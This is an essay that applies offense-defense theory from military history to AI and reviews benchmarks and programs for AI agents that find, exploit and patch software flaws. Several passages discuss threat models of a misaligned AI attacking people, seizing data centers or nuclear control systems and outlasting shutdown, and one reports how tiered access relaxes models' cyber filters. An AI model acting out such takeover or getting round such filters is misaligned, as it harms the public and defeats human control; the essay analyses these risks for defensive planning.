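Many critics doubt that anyone can say whether a technology favors offense. Armies can use tanks to attack or defend, and a tank's effect depends on the terrain, the tactics and the other weapons present. In the nineteenth century, railways moved armies faster while new rifles made it harder to advance under fire, and nobody has a good way to add up such effects. Fearon points out that the same invention could favor offense for one state and defense for another.

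Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied that nobody needs to classify weapons. They define the balance as a cost ratio and measure it for a particular pair of states by estimating how large a force the attacker would need to succeed, as military planners already do. This solves the problem for one pair of states but does not produce a single balance for the whole world.

Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their technology as well as possible, which matters a lot for defenders with worse AI. According to the conventional account, tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, but few leaders outside Germany realized it. By the 1970s, both NATO and the Soviet bloc had large tank forces and knew how to use them, and analysts thought the defender had the advantage even without nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that an innovation only one side has mastered changes the balance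 of power but may leave the offense-defense balance unchanged.

So a defense-dominant world, in this sense, can still contain states that lose quickly to a more skillful enemy. A careful developer facing a rival with much better AI is in a position more like France's in 1940 than NATO's in 1975. Jonathan Shimshoni, another critic, argued that technology doesn't determine the offense-defense balance because inventive commanders can almost always engineer an advantage. Fearon answers that Shimshoni confused winning with the balance itself, since defenders can be inventive too. That is a fair reply when the two sides are equally inventive, but it doesn't help a defender whose opponent is more inventive.

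### The First World War

The First World War is the standard example of leaders misjudging the offense-defense balance. Prussia had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 in short, decisive wars, and statesmen expected the next war to be similar. They therefore spent heavily on arms, settled their alliances in advance and prepared to move fast. Germany, with France on one side and Russia on the other, planned to defeat France quickly before turning to Russia. Then trenches, barbed wire and machine guns stopped nearly every attempted breakthrough on the Western Front for most of four years. The armies were also large enough to man a continuous line, which fits the later stage of OD-scaling.

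Defenders had a real advantage in 1914, but it did not prevent the First World War because the people deciding whether to attack didn't believe in it. Defenses therefore have to be visible to deter attackers. A misaligned AI might be easier to convince, since it could judge its chances better than the generals of 1914 did, but an attacker that can study a defense closely can also look for gaps in it.

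The trenches also protected invaders once they had dug in. Germany took much of Belgium and part of northern France in the first weeks of the war, and the strength of defense then made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. Defensive technology might likewise help an AI keep data centers or factories it had already seized.

The case has had more influence than a single war deserves. Fearon objects that the theory was drawn mainly from this war and then tested mainly against it, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. The hope of a quick victory persists. Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarizes "Easier to Start, Harder to Win," a farewell essay by Shashank Joshi, The Economist's outgoing defense editor. One theme of the essay is that sensors, satellites and drones have made battlefields much more transparent, which presumably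 makes it harder to surprise a defender who has them.

### Shields against missiles

Anti-missile systems are the standard example of a defense that can make war more likely. Nuclear peace depends on each side being able to hit back after a surprise attack. Suppose that two countries have 100 missiles each, and that either could destroy 90 of the other's by striking first. The victim would still have ten, enough to deter the attack. Now suppose that one country builds a shield that can stop ten missiles. The shield would do little against a surprise attack by all 100, but it would stop the ten that survived a first strike by its owner, so the owner could attack without being punished. Knowing this, the rival would have a reason to build more missiles or to fire first in a crisis. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that tightly limited such systems. The United States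 left the treaty in 2002.

Fearon also warns that an effective missile defense could make war more likely even without changing the offense-defense balance. War would be less destructive for attackers and defenders alike, so leaders would have less to fear from it. Better battlefield medicine could have the same effect.

Whether protection is stabilizing depends partly on who has it. If the state with the strongest AI is also the only one with good vaccines and secure networks, its weaker rivals lose their ability to retaliate. Protection that everyone can have, such as openly published vaccine designs and free security software, avoids this imbalance, which supports Buterin's insistence on open source. But it would still give every state less to fear from war.

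### Three centuries of European wars

Fearon tested the theory on European wars since 1648. Because nobody can add up the effects of different weapons, he judged the balance by how the wars went. He took long, indecisive wars between roughly equal opponents as a sign that defense had the advantage, and short, decisive ones as a sign that offense did. By this measure, defense was stronger before the French Revolution than in the century after Napoleon. Before the Revolution, improved fortresses had made war a long series of sieges.

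| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
| Such wars per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths per war involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |

War was more frequent and bloodier in the period when defense was stronger, the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera would predict. Other evidence fits their predictions better. Great powers have not fought one another directly on a large scale since they acquired nuclear weapons, which most theorists count as favoring defense. Distance also helps defenders, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbors or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water. Fearon calls the overall record mixed.

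Fearon attributes the peace of the nineteenth century to strong offense, which makes war a bigger gamble. When fortresses stop most invasions, a king can fight over a border town with little risk to his throne. After Napoleon, a king who lost a war might lose everything. Fearon illustrates this with a state that cares more about avoiding elimination than about gaining its last few provinces. (Formally, it values a share x of its region at √x.) If total victory and total defeat are equally likely, the state would accept any peace that left it at least 25 percent of the region. If victory, defeat, and a stalemate that leaves it half are all equally likely, it would hold out for 32 percent. The possibility of stalemate therefore leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

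Van Evera accepts the logic that strong offense should make policymakers cautious, but says that history offers very few who reacted that way. The dispute matters for partial protection because Bressler and colleagues' model also suggests that a moderate shift toward defense can leave states worse off. The centuries of siege warfare that Fearon describes look like a real example of frequent, drawn-out war under strong defense.

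### What the graph of war deaths can support

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology rarely shifts the balance between offense and defense. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. He adds that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s without hackers taking over the internet, and that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He suggests that the balance stays stable because every attacker also has to defend itself. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers need secure computers. He concludes that anyone who expects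 AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in 2024, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, that deaths in war don't measure the offense-defense balance. When defense is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people. France, for example, lost far more soldiers holding its line between 1914 and 1918 than it did when Germany conquered it in 1940. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and the strongest states have gained a large share of the world's land. O'Keefe notes that Russia, Canada, China and the United States hold about 30 percent of it, and he is 99 percent confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago held less than 1 percent.

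He also argues that a temporary advantage can be decisive. Stronger neighbors have destroyed many societies, and it didn't help the victims that those neighbors later had to defend themselves. The complete destruction of a small people barely changes a world average. These are also the cases most like a defender with much worse AI, so the graph can't show how defenders at a large disadvantage usually fared.

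O'Keefe reads one trend in the graph as bad news. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterward. A commenter suggested instead that wars have become larger without becoming more destructive for the countries in them. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely registers in the world figures, while the world wars drew in much of the planet. O'Keefe thought this was a good point.

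Adaptation can also hide a change in the offense-defense balance. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the American government responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. A count of assassinations would show little change, even though protecting the president had become far more expensive. The graph therefore supports the conclusion that huge changes in weapons need not produce a lasting rise in the share of people killed, at least when states have time to respond. It doesn't show how much adapting cost, or whether a defender could have adapted while its opponent was years ahead.

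### Two balances between the same two countries

A 2026 essay in The Course Correct draws on the military literature to criticize "naive defensive acceleration," the idea that safety from new technologies comes mainly from speeding up defensive ones. According to the essay, speeding them up should do some good, but the current enthusiasm is a "cult of the defensive," comparable to the faith in attack before 1914. One of the essay's main criticisms is that people speak of a single balance between offense and defense, when two rivals always have two balances, one for each direction of attack.

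Its example returns to the two invented countries, flat and exposed Countryland and mountainous Nationplace, which now also has an army built for attack. If Countryland tries to seize half of Nationplace, the balance is still 3 to 1. If Nationplace attacks, it is 1 to 6, so Countryland must spend $6 to stop each dollar of attack. Countryland is therefore at a disadvantage either way, but a smaller one when it attacks. Nationplace has the advantage either way, and its advantage is twice as large when it attacks. Multiplying the two ratios gives what Glaser and Kaufmann call the compound balance:

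3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

Since the result is below 1, both countries lean toward attack, even though one of the two balances strongly favors defense. If Countryland builds walls that cut the cost of stopping a dollar of attack from $6 to $1, the compound balance rises to 3, and both lean toward defense. Cutting the cost to $3 would be enough to end the lean toward attack, because the compound balance would then be exactly 1.

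The calculation shows only where each country's money goes furthest if there is going to be a war. Countryland might still prefer peace to an attack that costs it three times what the defense costs. The compound balance also depends on what each side wants. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, where its ratio is only 1 to 1, the balance would fall to 1 to 6.

The idea is still useful for thinking about AI. People can attack a misaligned AI by shutting it down, and the AI can attack people. If shutting it down is easy now and stopping it later would be hard, it may be a mistake to wait and rely on better defenses. The Course Correct similarly argues that people worried about catastrophe have put too much into defensive technology and too little into the institutions that build alliances, investigate risks and neutralize threats.

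### When strong fields make up for weak ones

A supporter of Buterin's program might answer that strong defense in some fields can make up for weak defense in others. His own examples give this some support. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he says that mountains protected Switzerland for the roughly four years it was surrounded by Nazi-held territory. He also says that Ukraine, which had almost no navy, cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine used missiles and drones to make up for its lack of ships, though with modern equipment and Western help it was not far behind technologically.

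Mountains helped Switzerland because an invading army had to cross them. A strong defense in one field protects a weak defense in another mostly when the attacker has to get through the strong one. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of defeating a country's software security and a 90 percent chance of defeating its protection against disease. If the attack needs both to succeed, the chance is 9 percent, and good software security protects the country. If either is enough, the chance is 91 percent, and good software security makes almost no difference. The first case applies to an attacker that must hack a laboratory to make a pathogen, and the second to one that has its own laboratory.

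Strong defenses in some fields can also free up money for weaker ones. If a country with 100 units to spend can secure three fields for 10 units each, it has 70 left for the fourth. Even if the defender must spend 5 units there for every 1 the attacker spends, that is enough to hold off an attacker who spends 14. This works as long as more spending helps and the attacker isn't much richer. A country that can feed itself and keep its power on during an epidemic may also survive an attack that it failed to prevent.

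Averaging offense-defense balances can hide a serious threat. *The Course Correct* tries combining Countryland's improved compound balance of 3 to 1 with a balance of 1 to 50 against a third country that has biological weapons. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 4. If Countryland raised the first balance to 50 to 1, the mean would be 1 to 1, but the biological threat would be unchanged. The essay leaves open how to combine balances. Biology is probably the field to worry about. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, reports that Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favors the attacker.

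A defensive advantage may not last, either. In ancient China the Mohists, a school of philosophers, helped cities build better walls. According to the interview's summary, these walls reduced the toll of invasions until siege technology overcame them.

### From states to individuals and AI systems

Most of the dangers that Jervis and Van Evera describe come from governments that fear one another. A lone attacker has no borders to defend and isn't in an arms race, so making a city safer doesn't prompt him to arm, as it might a rival state. For this reason, anti-missile systems are a poor guide to the effects of air filters. But Tabarrok's argument for stability also fails here, because someone who doesn't expect to survive his attack has nothing to defend afterward. Rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, whatever has happened to the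 offense-defense balance between states. The defender in such cases is also rarely behind.

Misaligned AI is further from the historical record. O'Keefe, like Christiano, thinks an AI could use weapons that harm people but not itself. It could also keep its inventions secret for longer than states have, or build weapons that people can't operate. The symmetry that might explain Tabarrok's graph would then be missing.

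Fearon's reason for caution may also disappear. His states avoid risky wars because they fear elimination. An AI that cared only about its expected share of the future would value an even chance of getting everything or nothing the same as a guaranteed half, and adding an equal chance of a stalemate wouldn't change that.

One commenter suggested that people could learn more from how humans have treated rainforests, buffalo and rats than from wars between states. O'Keefe agreed that conflicts between species might be the better model in the extreme case, but thought that offense and defense would still matter for particular targets. He gave the example of nuclear weapons. An AI wouldn't need to invent anything to use them, so the outcome would depend on whether people could keep it from seizing the systems that control them.

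## Experiments with AI agents that attack and repair software

Researchers can repeat a contest between software attackers and defenders while changing the AI model on one side, which they can't do with a war. They give an AI agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on its own, a program with known flaws and count how many it finds, exploits or repairs. Most experiments have had no opponent or have used the same model on both sides, so their results are better evidence of what defensive AI can do than of how far it can safely lag behind the attacker's AI.

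### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Systems in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. On average, teams in the final submitted a patch in 45 minutes. Their systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11.

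DARPA describes the final patching rate as "68% of the vulnerabilities identified," but the 43 patched flaws were 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those the teams found. These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a defender who ran only one of them would probably have done worse.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a successful task could be a repair, a proof that a flaw exists or a correct assessment of a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. The cost per flaw was this high partly because seven teams were working on the same programs. It may still be cheap for a flaw in software that hospitals or banks depend on.

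The models were ordinary commercial ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported that Theori, which came third, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But the contest had no attackers, so it didn't test defense against a stronger AI. In the 2025 final, AI did a lot of useful repair work but left about a third of the planted flaws in place. In the twenty-flaw illustration, a defender who left that share unrepaired would almost certainly suffer a break-in.

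### Scoring attack and repair on the same flaws

A benchmark can compare attack and repair more directly by having the same agents do both on the same software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Outside researchers had reported the flaws for rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task an agent had to find a flaw in the code, in the Exploit task it had to use a flaw described to it, and in the Patch task it had to remove one. A patch passed if the software still worked and a prepared attack now failed. Each agent had up to three attempts.

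| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five agents that the researchers built | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

The three commercial coding tools were much better at repair than at attack, while the researchers' own agents were about equally good at both. o4-mini was a smaller model than o3 and a worse attacker, but it repaired just as many flaws. This result is the most relevant to a defender whose AI is behind the attacker's, because it suggests that repairing a flaw someone has already described may not require the best available AI.

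Finding the flaw was much harder. The best agent succeeded at Detect in five of 40 cases (12.5 percent), and a defender can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about. The Patch scores may also be too generous, because the evaluators tried only one prepared attack on each repaired program, and a patch that blocked it might not block a similar one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing against more attacks would give more confidence in a patch.

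By 2026 models were scoring close to 100 percent on some older tests. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of the 300 repair tasks in an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, with a budget of at most $5 per task. It gives two reasons why this score may overstate the model's ability. The flaws were public, so the model may have remembered the developers' fixes from its training data. SEC-bench also tried only one attack on each program, so a patch could pass by hiding the crash without fixing the flaw.

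Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tried to remove both problems. They planted new flaws in real open-source programs to make 250 tasks, covering 185 types of weakness. The agent received the code and a description of the threats the program faced, but nobody told it what was wrong, where, or in how many places. It had an hour, with no internet access. To pass, it had to block the researchers' attacks and keep the program working. They ran eleven agents four times on each task, and these three show the range of results near the top:

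| Model | Average success per attempt | Success in at least one of four | Success in all four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 53% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 37% | $0.04 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded almost as often as the leading models at about a fiftieth of the price of Opus 5.5, and with four attempts it slightly overtook Astra. But a defender with four attempted repairs has to know which one worked. The researchers could test the repairs because they had written the attacks, whereas a defender facing an unknown flaw usually can't. The share of tasks that a model gets right every time is therefore a better measure, and Flash was well behind on it. Combining agents that fail on different tasks may still help. Together, the three agents that solved the most tasks repaired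 226 of the 250 programs at least once, while the best single agent repaired 198.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also counted refusals by the model's safety filter as failures. This is reasonable when scoring a defender who can't turn the filter off, but a low score may then reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

CWE-bench measures only repair, and *ExploitGym* (2026), with 898 real flaws, measures only exploitation. The tasks differ in difficulty, so subtracting one score from the other does not give an offense-defense balance. We can still ask whether weaker models fall further behind at attack or at repair. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its maker planned to release for anyone to download. The test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page programs in Google's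 Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. On CWE-bench, a later model in the same series, Kimi K3.1 Pro, succeeded 45 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the leader. If this pattern is general, having a weaker model sets a defender back less than it does an attacker. This is only a hint, because the comparison uses two different tests and two different Kimi models.

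### Attackers and defenders in the same contest

Unlike benchmarks, attack/defense contests include an opponent. Each team gets an identical vulnerable machine and must protect its own while breaking into the other's. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each match lasted 15 minutes and had two teams, giving 46 attacks and 46 defenses in total.

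| What counted as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest definition of success, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). This lead disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running, as a real company would need to. Attackers then did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Many defending agents had broken something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

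Balassone and colleagues conclude that their results challenge claims that AI gives attackers an inherent advantage, but the data are too limited to show that the two sides are equal. Under the strictest definition of a successful defense, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defenders to a 29.7-point advantage for attackers. Attack and defense are also scored differently, because a team that patched nothing counts as having failed to defend even if nobody entered its machine. In a few of the 33 failed attacks, the researchers couldn't tell whether the defense had worked or the attacker had missed the flaw, made a mistake in using it or done nothing. They also sometimes had to redirect agents. The paper's first two authors work for Alias Robotics, the company that developed the software running the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

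Because both sides used the same model, the study tests the claim only for attackers and defenders of equal capability. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used different models, with alias1 playing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines. The models succeeded at only 20 to 40 percent of the challenges and did worse at defense than at attack. But each team attacked and defended at once, so the final score doesn't show whether the team with the weaker model could have held out if it had only defended.

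### A network that nobody was defending

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures what an attacker can do by itself. Taking over its simulated corporate network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. In the July test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

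The network had no active defenders to watch for intruders, shut off infected machines or change stolen passwords. AISI acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its simulated networks lack security, and Woodward and Rogoyski call this one weakly defended. They also report a finding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which doesn't hinder an attacker when nobody is monitoring the network. The completion rates therefore show that the strongest models can carry out a long attack without help, but not how often such an attack would succeed against a monitored network.

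AISI's tests are more useful for estimating how far behind a defender might be. On its cyber tasks, the downloadable model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025, downloadable models had lagged the frontier by six to ten months. An organization that can't access the best closed models, or doesn't trust their owners, might therefore be about half a year behind, the same length of time that Davidson and Kokotajlo argued over. AISI warns that the recent gap doesn't predict whether downloadable models will soon match Mythos Preview.

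### What AISLE gave the smaller models

Defenders without access to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, are at less of a disadvantage than they feared if much weaker models can find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested this in April 2026 and published the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight small or cheap models he tried found a serious 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

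The models' inputs matter more than their score. Fort cut the flawed function out of the operating system and gave it to each model, explaining its purpose and which data came from the network. Some of his prompts for other flaws included hints about what to consider. The models answered from that text alone, without tools or the ability to run code. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had found the flaw in the full code base. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the small models had been shown where to look and what kind of thing to look for.

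Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would do by themselves. He argues that a good system can do the narrowing down by splitting a program into pieces and sending each one to a cheap model. He may be right, but his test didn't include that step. The models also differed sharply on a harder flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one identified the whole problem, and one declared the code secure.

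After a reader asked how the models would judge the FreeBSD function once its developers had fixed it, Fort ran the same comparison on the original and repaired versions, up to three times per model. The models found the flaw in the original every time, but they called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. Only one model was right about both versions in all three runs. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have gotten a perfect score on the original test.

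False alarms like these matter much more when a defender scans a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain flaws, and a cheap model catches all ten but wrongly reports 1 percent of the rest. Its users get ten real reports and about 100 false ones. At the rate in Fort's test, they would get more than 6,000 false ones, though the repaired function in that test was probably harder to judge than typical code. A person or tool better than the cheap model has to sort these reports, which might justify paying for a stronger model. Fort agrees that sorting is essential and thinks a well-designed system can do it.

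In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* on another forum, Fort separated these "toy experiments with tiny models" from his company's real work. AISLE reports finding more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, using a range of models that includes some of Anthropic's. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort used public credits for confirmed flaws to argue that his company matches Mythos Preview. These credits are stronger evidence than the replication, because nobody told AISLE's system where the flaws were. But Fort is promoting his own company, and public credits undercount Anthropic's findings. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched and therefore secret.

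The replication suggests that the newest model matters less than Anthropic's announcement implied, at least for finding flaws, but it doesn't show that the side with weaker AI wins. If smaller models can find flaws, that helps anyone without the best AI, including criminals as well as careful developers.

### A small defender against a frontier attacker

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) deliberately tested a weaker defending model against a stronger attacker. AI agents attacked simulated networks, first with no defender and then with a defending agent that secured the machines and responded to intrusions during the attack. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model that organizations can run on their own computers. The attacker used a frontier model against both. Alias2-mini was much weaker as an attacker. It captured none of the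 hidden files (flags) that mark a successful intrusion on one test network, and 1 of 27 on another.

alias2-mini defended surprisingly well in some settings. On an open-source set of test networks, it denied the attacker as many flags as Opus 4.6 did, and it finished its first round of hardening in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for the larger model. With the best arrangement of defenders, the attacker's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero in two of those networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. On a network modeled on military intelligence, the attacker had taken all 16 machines when there was no defender. Both models held off the attacker there, though alias2-mini benefited from security measures already in place.

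The small model, alias2-mini, failed to defend a simulated company network. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took three times as long and captured 45 percent fewer machines. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 left in place, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and at one point locked itself out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that knowing the network better than the attacker does can't make up for the difference in ability when the defender has to exercise judgment during the attack.

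This fits the distinction between armor and hunting. Alias2-mini was good enough to close openings before the attacker reached them, but it couldn't outmaneuver a stronger opponent already inside. The experiment doesn't show whether a careful developer could rely on this result as the gap between the models grows, because it tested only one small model and never measured that model's lag in months. Where both defenders stopped everything, the network was too easy to defend for the test to show which one would have failed first against a better attacker. Most of the researchers come from Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. No published experiment appears to have widened the gap step by step until the defense failed.

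The attacker's ability to adapt may matter as much as the capability gap between attacker and defender. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tested an AI defender mostly on a simulated power-distribution network. The attacker kept retrying, recreated accounts that the defender had removed, and could run several attacks at once. When the warning signs were clear, the defender contained the attacks completely. But the attacker couldn't observe the defender's decisions and change its plans, and *BlueSTAR* describes defending against an attacker that can as an open problem. A stronger model would presumably be better at adapting this way.

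### What the tests leave out

In all these experiments, a repair takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, so none of them includes a patch gap. The 45 minutes in DARPA's contest covers only writing the patch. After the final, DARPA offered the teams $1.4 million to apply their tools to real projects, and tracked how they dealt with the projects' maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws in widely used software by March 2026. Finding a flaw doesn't by itself protect the people who run the software, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

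The programs in the benchmarks are also unusually easy to repair. Each comes with its source code, a working environment and tests that show whether a change broke something. A hospital may run a scanner whose manufacturer went out of business and left none of these behind. Even the best repair agent can't patch such a machine, so the hospital may only be able to isolate or replace it. Attackers in these contests couldn't seek out such machines, because the researchers assigned their targets.

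These tests also mostly leave out people. An agent usually controls the machines it defends and can change them without asking anyone. A company that had seen agents break their own services would probably want a person to approve each change, which is the kind of control that Byrnes thinks weakens a defending AI. The attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Even with a better model, a defender would still have to persuade people to fix these weaknesses.

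## Software security in practice since restricted models were given to defenders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest hacking models only to selected defenders, which let outsiders see how far AI-assisted repairs got in practice. These defenders had better AI than nearly all of their attackers, so their successes don't show that a defender with weaker AI would hold out. Their difficulties are more informative, because if defenders with the best AI can't get fixes written and installed in time, defenders with worse AI will probably have the same trouble.

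### Who got the models

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7 because it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely. Anthropic was trying to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, but it warned that the buffer might be too short, because defending the world's software could take years while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

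OpenAI admitted more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it began in February. In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that the program was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also gave a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government institutes that test AI. A second program, Daybreak, supplies models to security companies to use in their products. By August, it had 16 major security vendors as partners, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix reported flaws. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had joined, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL. A wider program reaches more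 defenders but also gives impostors more chances to get in.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three levels of access. To test what each level allows, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that, with an ordinary user's access, the safety filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of special access, meant for defensive work, they blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. At the next level, meant for authorized simulated attacks, they blocked none and 34 attempts succeeded.

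The test shows how much of a model's ability the filters can withhold from people without approval. But it is Anthropic's own test, and its 50 straightforward attempts don't show how well the filters would work against someone determined to get around them. The test also measured skill at attack, so the low score at the defensive level doesn't mean the model is bad at repairs.

### What the defenders found

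Mozilla's engineers scanned the Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. They then scanned it with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and fixed 271 in version 150, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). This wasn't a controlled comparison. The engineers may have learned from the first scan how to run the second, but the first scan had also removed some of the flaws that were easiest to find.

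The stronger model seems to have helped mainly by finding more bugs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but no human team could have found 271 of them so fast. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued that the flaws are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all."

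If Holley is right, Firefox is approaching the later stage of OD-scaling, which favors defenders. But finding 271 flaws doesn't show how many remain, and programmers add new code in every version. Holley's claim will be much more plausible if successively stronger models scan the browser and each finds fewer flaws than the last.

In a progress report on May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July. That number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic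 opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

Partners had repaired far fewer flaws. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports 33 organizations in the survey and just over 9,300 patches released. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7 percent of the flaws would have been fixed, though a patch can fix several. There were more than 33,000 of the most serious flaws alone, over three times the number of patches.

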